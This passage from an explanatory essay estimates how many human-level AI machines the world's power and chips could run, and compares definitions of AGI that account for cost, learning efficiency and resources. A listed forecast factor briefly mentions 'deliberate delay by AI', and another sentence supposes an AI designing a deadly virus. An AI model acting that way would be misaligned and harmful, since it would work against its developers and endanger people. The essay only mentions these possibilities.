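The brain's budget is a meaningful standard for a robot in a collapsed building or on Mars, which can't rely on a server. Even so, a humanoid that draws 460 watts can spare about 100 for thinking, well above the brain's 20. The Jetson Thor computer is rated at 5.2×10¹⁴ 8-bit operations a second, five times Byrnes's estimate of what human-level AI needs and half of Carlsmith's. A robot could also supply the 130 watts that Rubin chips would need for Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but not the 13 kilowatts they would need for the top of his range.

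Rated speed also overstates Thor's practical performance, because Thor takes almost half a second to read its 128 gigabytes of memory once. In Maheshwari's benchmarks, it generated 12.6 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter language model while handling up to eight requests at once. At full power that is about 10 joules per token, three times what Yang and Armour measured for a larger model on busy data-centre GPUs. A robot working alone has few requests to combine, so it loses much of the efficiency that data centres gain by processing many requests together.

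### How many machines the power supply could run

The number of machines that can run at once is the available power divided by the power each one draws. Gartner (2026) forecasts that AI servers will draw an average of 20 gigawatts in 2026 and that data centres of all kinds will draw 64.

The world generated 31,779 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to a figure from the energy think tank Ember reported in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). The International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026. If generation grows at the same rate, it will reach about 32,900 terawatt-hours, an average of 3.8 terawatts.

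The table shows how many machines each supply could run if every machine did one person's work at human speed. It leaves out cooling, which would lower the numbers in the last row by about a quarter.

| Electricity supply in 2026 | Average power | Machines at 20 watts | Machines at 1 kilowatt | Machines at 20 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 20 gigawatts | 1 billion | 20 million | 1 million |
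| All data centres, including cooling | 64 gigawatts | 3.2 billion | 64 million | 3.2 million |
| All the world's electricity | 3.8 terawatts | 190 billion | 3.8 billion | 190 million |

Data centres' electricity use in 2025 is uncertain. Gartner estimated 447 terawatt-hours and the IEA 485, while Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, report 788 from the Energy Institute, a professional body. The choice of estimate changes the number of machines by less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of a thousand for the machine's power draw.

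A machine can work 168 hours a week, about as much as four people who each work 40. The power used by today's AI servers could run a million 20-kilowatt machines, enough to replace about 4 million workers, or roughly 0.1% of the world's 3.5 billion. Even if people used electricity for nothing else, the world's whole supply could run only enough of these machines to replace less than a quarter of all workers. If each machine needed 1 kilowatt, the power used by today's AI servers could run enough of them to replace about 84 million workers. At 20 watts each, it could run enough to replace all 3.5 billion.

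A 20-kilowatt machine would thus prove the any-budget claim without changing most people's jobs. Scarcity could also make it too expensive for ordinary work. The 2026 estimate put its running cost at about $18 an hour, but if only a million such machines existed, their owners could rent them to the highest bidders. Drug companies and banks might pay hundreds of dollars an hour, which would be too much for work such as answering a shop's telephone.

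But the supply is growing quickly. Gartner expects AI servers to use 47% more electricity in 2027 than in 2026. If that growth continued and the machines still drew 20 kilowatts each, they could do a tenth of the world's work after about 11 years. They would then use power equal to 44% of all the electricity generated in 2026. If chips also became 40% more efficient each year, it would take about six years and far less power.

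Developers may not be able to grow that fast. Gartner considers power availability the current constraint on AI capacity. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that grid connections are slow, so American developers plan to generate electricity on site from natural gas. But orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and turbines are now scarce. Only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects that the IEA tracks by satellite have begun clearing land or building. A data centre with its own gas plant also needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to keep the supply reliable.

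Ostrovsky is more optimistic, because energy costs little compared with chips, so anyone who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. Data centres could also draw on the existing American grid, which would have 76 gigawatts to spare if they partly shut down at times of peak demand, cutting their yearly energy use by 0.25%. That would be enough for 3.8 million of the 20-kilowatt machines, not counting the power for cooling.

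More electricity wouldn't help without more chips, and those need high-bandwidth memory. The IEA expects a shortage of this memory to last until at least the end of 2027, which limits how many machines people can build.

The number of chips gives a separate estimate of how many human equivalents could run. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that, by January 2026, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. An H100 is rated at 2×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so the chips' combined rated speed is about 3×10²² FLOP/s. That would be enough for 30 million human equivalents at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 300,000 at the top of his range, and only 30 at Dettmers's 10²¹. Computing capacity has grown since, but not enough to run large numbers of human equivalents at Dettmers's estimate.

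Thirty machines could still matter a great deal if each could do something no person can, and a few hundred thousand could matter if they all worked on designing better chips. There would be too few machines to replace the workforce, at least at first, but they could have large effects in fields where a small number of very able people produce most of the results.

### Definitions that include a cost

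If human-level AI is defined by ability alone, a machine can qualify however expensive it is. The advantage is that the answer doesn't change with the price of chips. But a machine too expensive for anyone to use could meet the definition, so a forecast of when such a machine will arrive is little help in predicting jobs or wages.

Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest used a stricter definition, under which AGI had to be quick and affordable to train and able to do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". In their entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) called this "transformative AGI" and set the limit at $25 an hour, including a share of the training cost and a robot body where the work needs one. They chose a figure above what 90% of the world's workers earn so that their forecast wouldn't depend on a technicality about price.

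By their definition, a machine as intelligent as a person doesn't count if it needs too much computing, even if it could advise governments, write best-selling books and publish well-cited papers. Robots that could do most human labour also don't count if they cost more than low-paid workers.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance that transformative AGI would exist by 2043. They reached this figure by multiplying the probabilities of ten events, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

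- People invent the necessary algorithms: 60%.
- They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do: 40%.
- Running costs fall below $25 an hour: 16%.
- They build cheap, capable robots in large numbers: 60%.
- They greatly expand the production of chips and power: 46%.
- Regulation, deliberate delay by AI, war, pandemics and depressions don't prevent it: 70%, 90%, 70%, 90% and 95%.

The cost requirement has the lowest probability in the forecast. Removing the requirements for low cost, robots and mass production, while keeping the other numbers the same, raises the result from 0.4% to about 9%. The forecast is therefore mainly about whether AGI will be cheap and widespread by 2043, and someone could accept it and still think an expensive AGI is quite likely by then. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI is possible, and that even transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100.

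Their low figure for cost depends on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, close to Dettmers's. They gave an 80% chance that an AGI would need between 1/10,000 and 10,000 times as much computing power as the brain. They expected hardware to improve by no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years.

At 2026 prices, $25 an hour pays for about 18 accelerators, including electricity and cooling. If each is as fast as an Nvidia B200, their combined rated speed is about 8×10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At the same prices, 10²⁰ FLOP/s would cost about $30,000 an hour, 10²¹ about $300,000, and Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ about 30 cents. Whether AGI can meet the $25 limit depends far more on how much computation it needs than on the exact limit.

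It makes sense to include cost when asking how AI will affect the economy, because a machine can't replace many workers if it costs more than they do. But with a cost limit in the definition, a machine just over the limit at $26 an hour would become AGI if electricity got slightly cheaper, even though it could do nothing new. The limit would also exclude a machine that replaced a surgeon for $200 an hour, which an employer might gladly pay. And Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that cost is irrelevant to some of the dangers people worry about, such as an AI that designs a deadly virus, because it would need to do so only once.

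François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. In a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill alone is a poor measure, because a developer can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data. His definition compares the skill a system gains with the knowledge it started with and the experience it needed. It doesn't include energy or money, so a machine that drew 20 megawatts would count as highly intelligent if it could master new tasks from a few examples.

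ARC Prize, a contest Chollet co-founded, does take money into account, reporting the cost per task beside each system's score. Its puzzles show a few examples of how one pattern of coloured squares turns into another, and the solver has to work out the rule. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% within the organisers' spending limit, and 88% with 172 times as much computing. The more expensive run was more capable but much less efficient. Because ARC Prize reports both score and cost, it doesn't have to set a cost above which a machine no longer counts as intelligent.

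*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post from November 2025, makes fast learning a requirement for AGI. Its main example is AlphaStar, a program that reached the top level of the video game *StarCraft II* after the equivalent of 60,000 years of practice. Even if a professional player has practiced for 23 years, the program needed about 2,600 times as much. The post argues that such a system fails when its opponents change their strategy, and that nearly all jobs involve this kind of change. More data can't always make up for slow learning, because some work, such as psychotherapy, has very few recordings to learn from.

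This is a better reason to include efficiency than the cost of electricity, because a machine that can't learn on the job may be unable to do the job at all. But slow learning is less of a handicap when millions of copies can share what one has learned. A machine that had learned every existing occupation at enormous expense would fail the post's definition but could still do most people's work.

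The post also argues that the resources required would be impossible to supply. It cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that repeating the increase developers had already made in reinforcement learning, one kind of training, would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This is a serious objection to relying on reinforcement learning alone, but the post doesn't estimate how much training human-level AI needs. It also said that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field, but within a year OpenAI's models had solved long-standing problems in mathematics.

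Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system has to deal with unexpected problems in real time, without enough information or computing power to find the best answer, so it must choose what to attend to. Block's conversation machine isn't intelligent by this definition, because its programmers have already worked out every reply and given it all the memory it needs.

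Wang's definition doesn't limit the size of the budget. A data centre that draws a gigawatt still has finite resources, and it counts as intelligent if it faces more problems than it can fully solve and handles them sensibly. The definition helps explain why intelligence is useful, since a machine with unlimited time and memory could try everything. Its weakness is that it depends on how a machine works as well as what it achieves. A machine could do all of a person's work and still fail Wang's test if its designers had given it a fixed procedure and ample computing power for every task.
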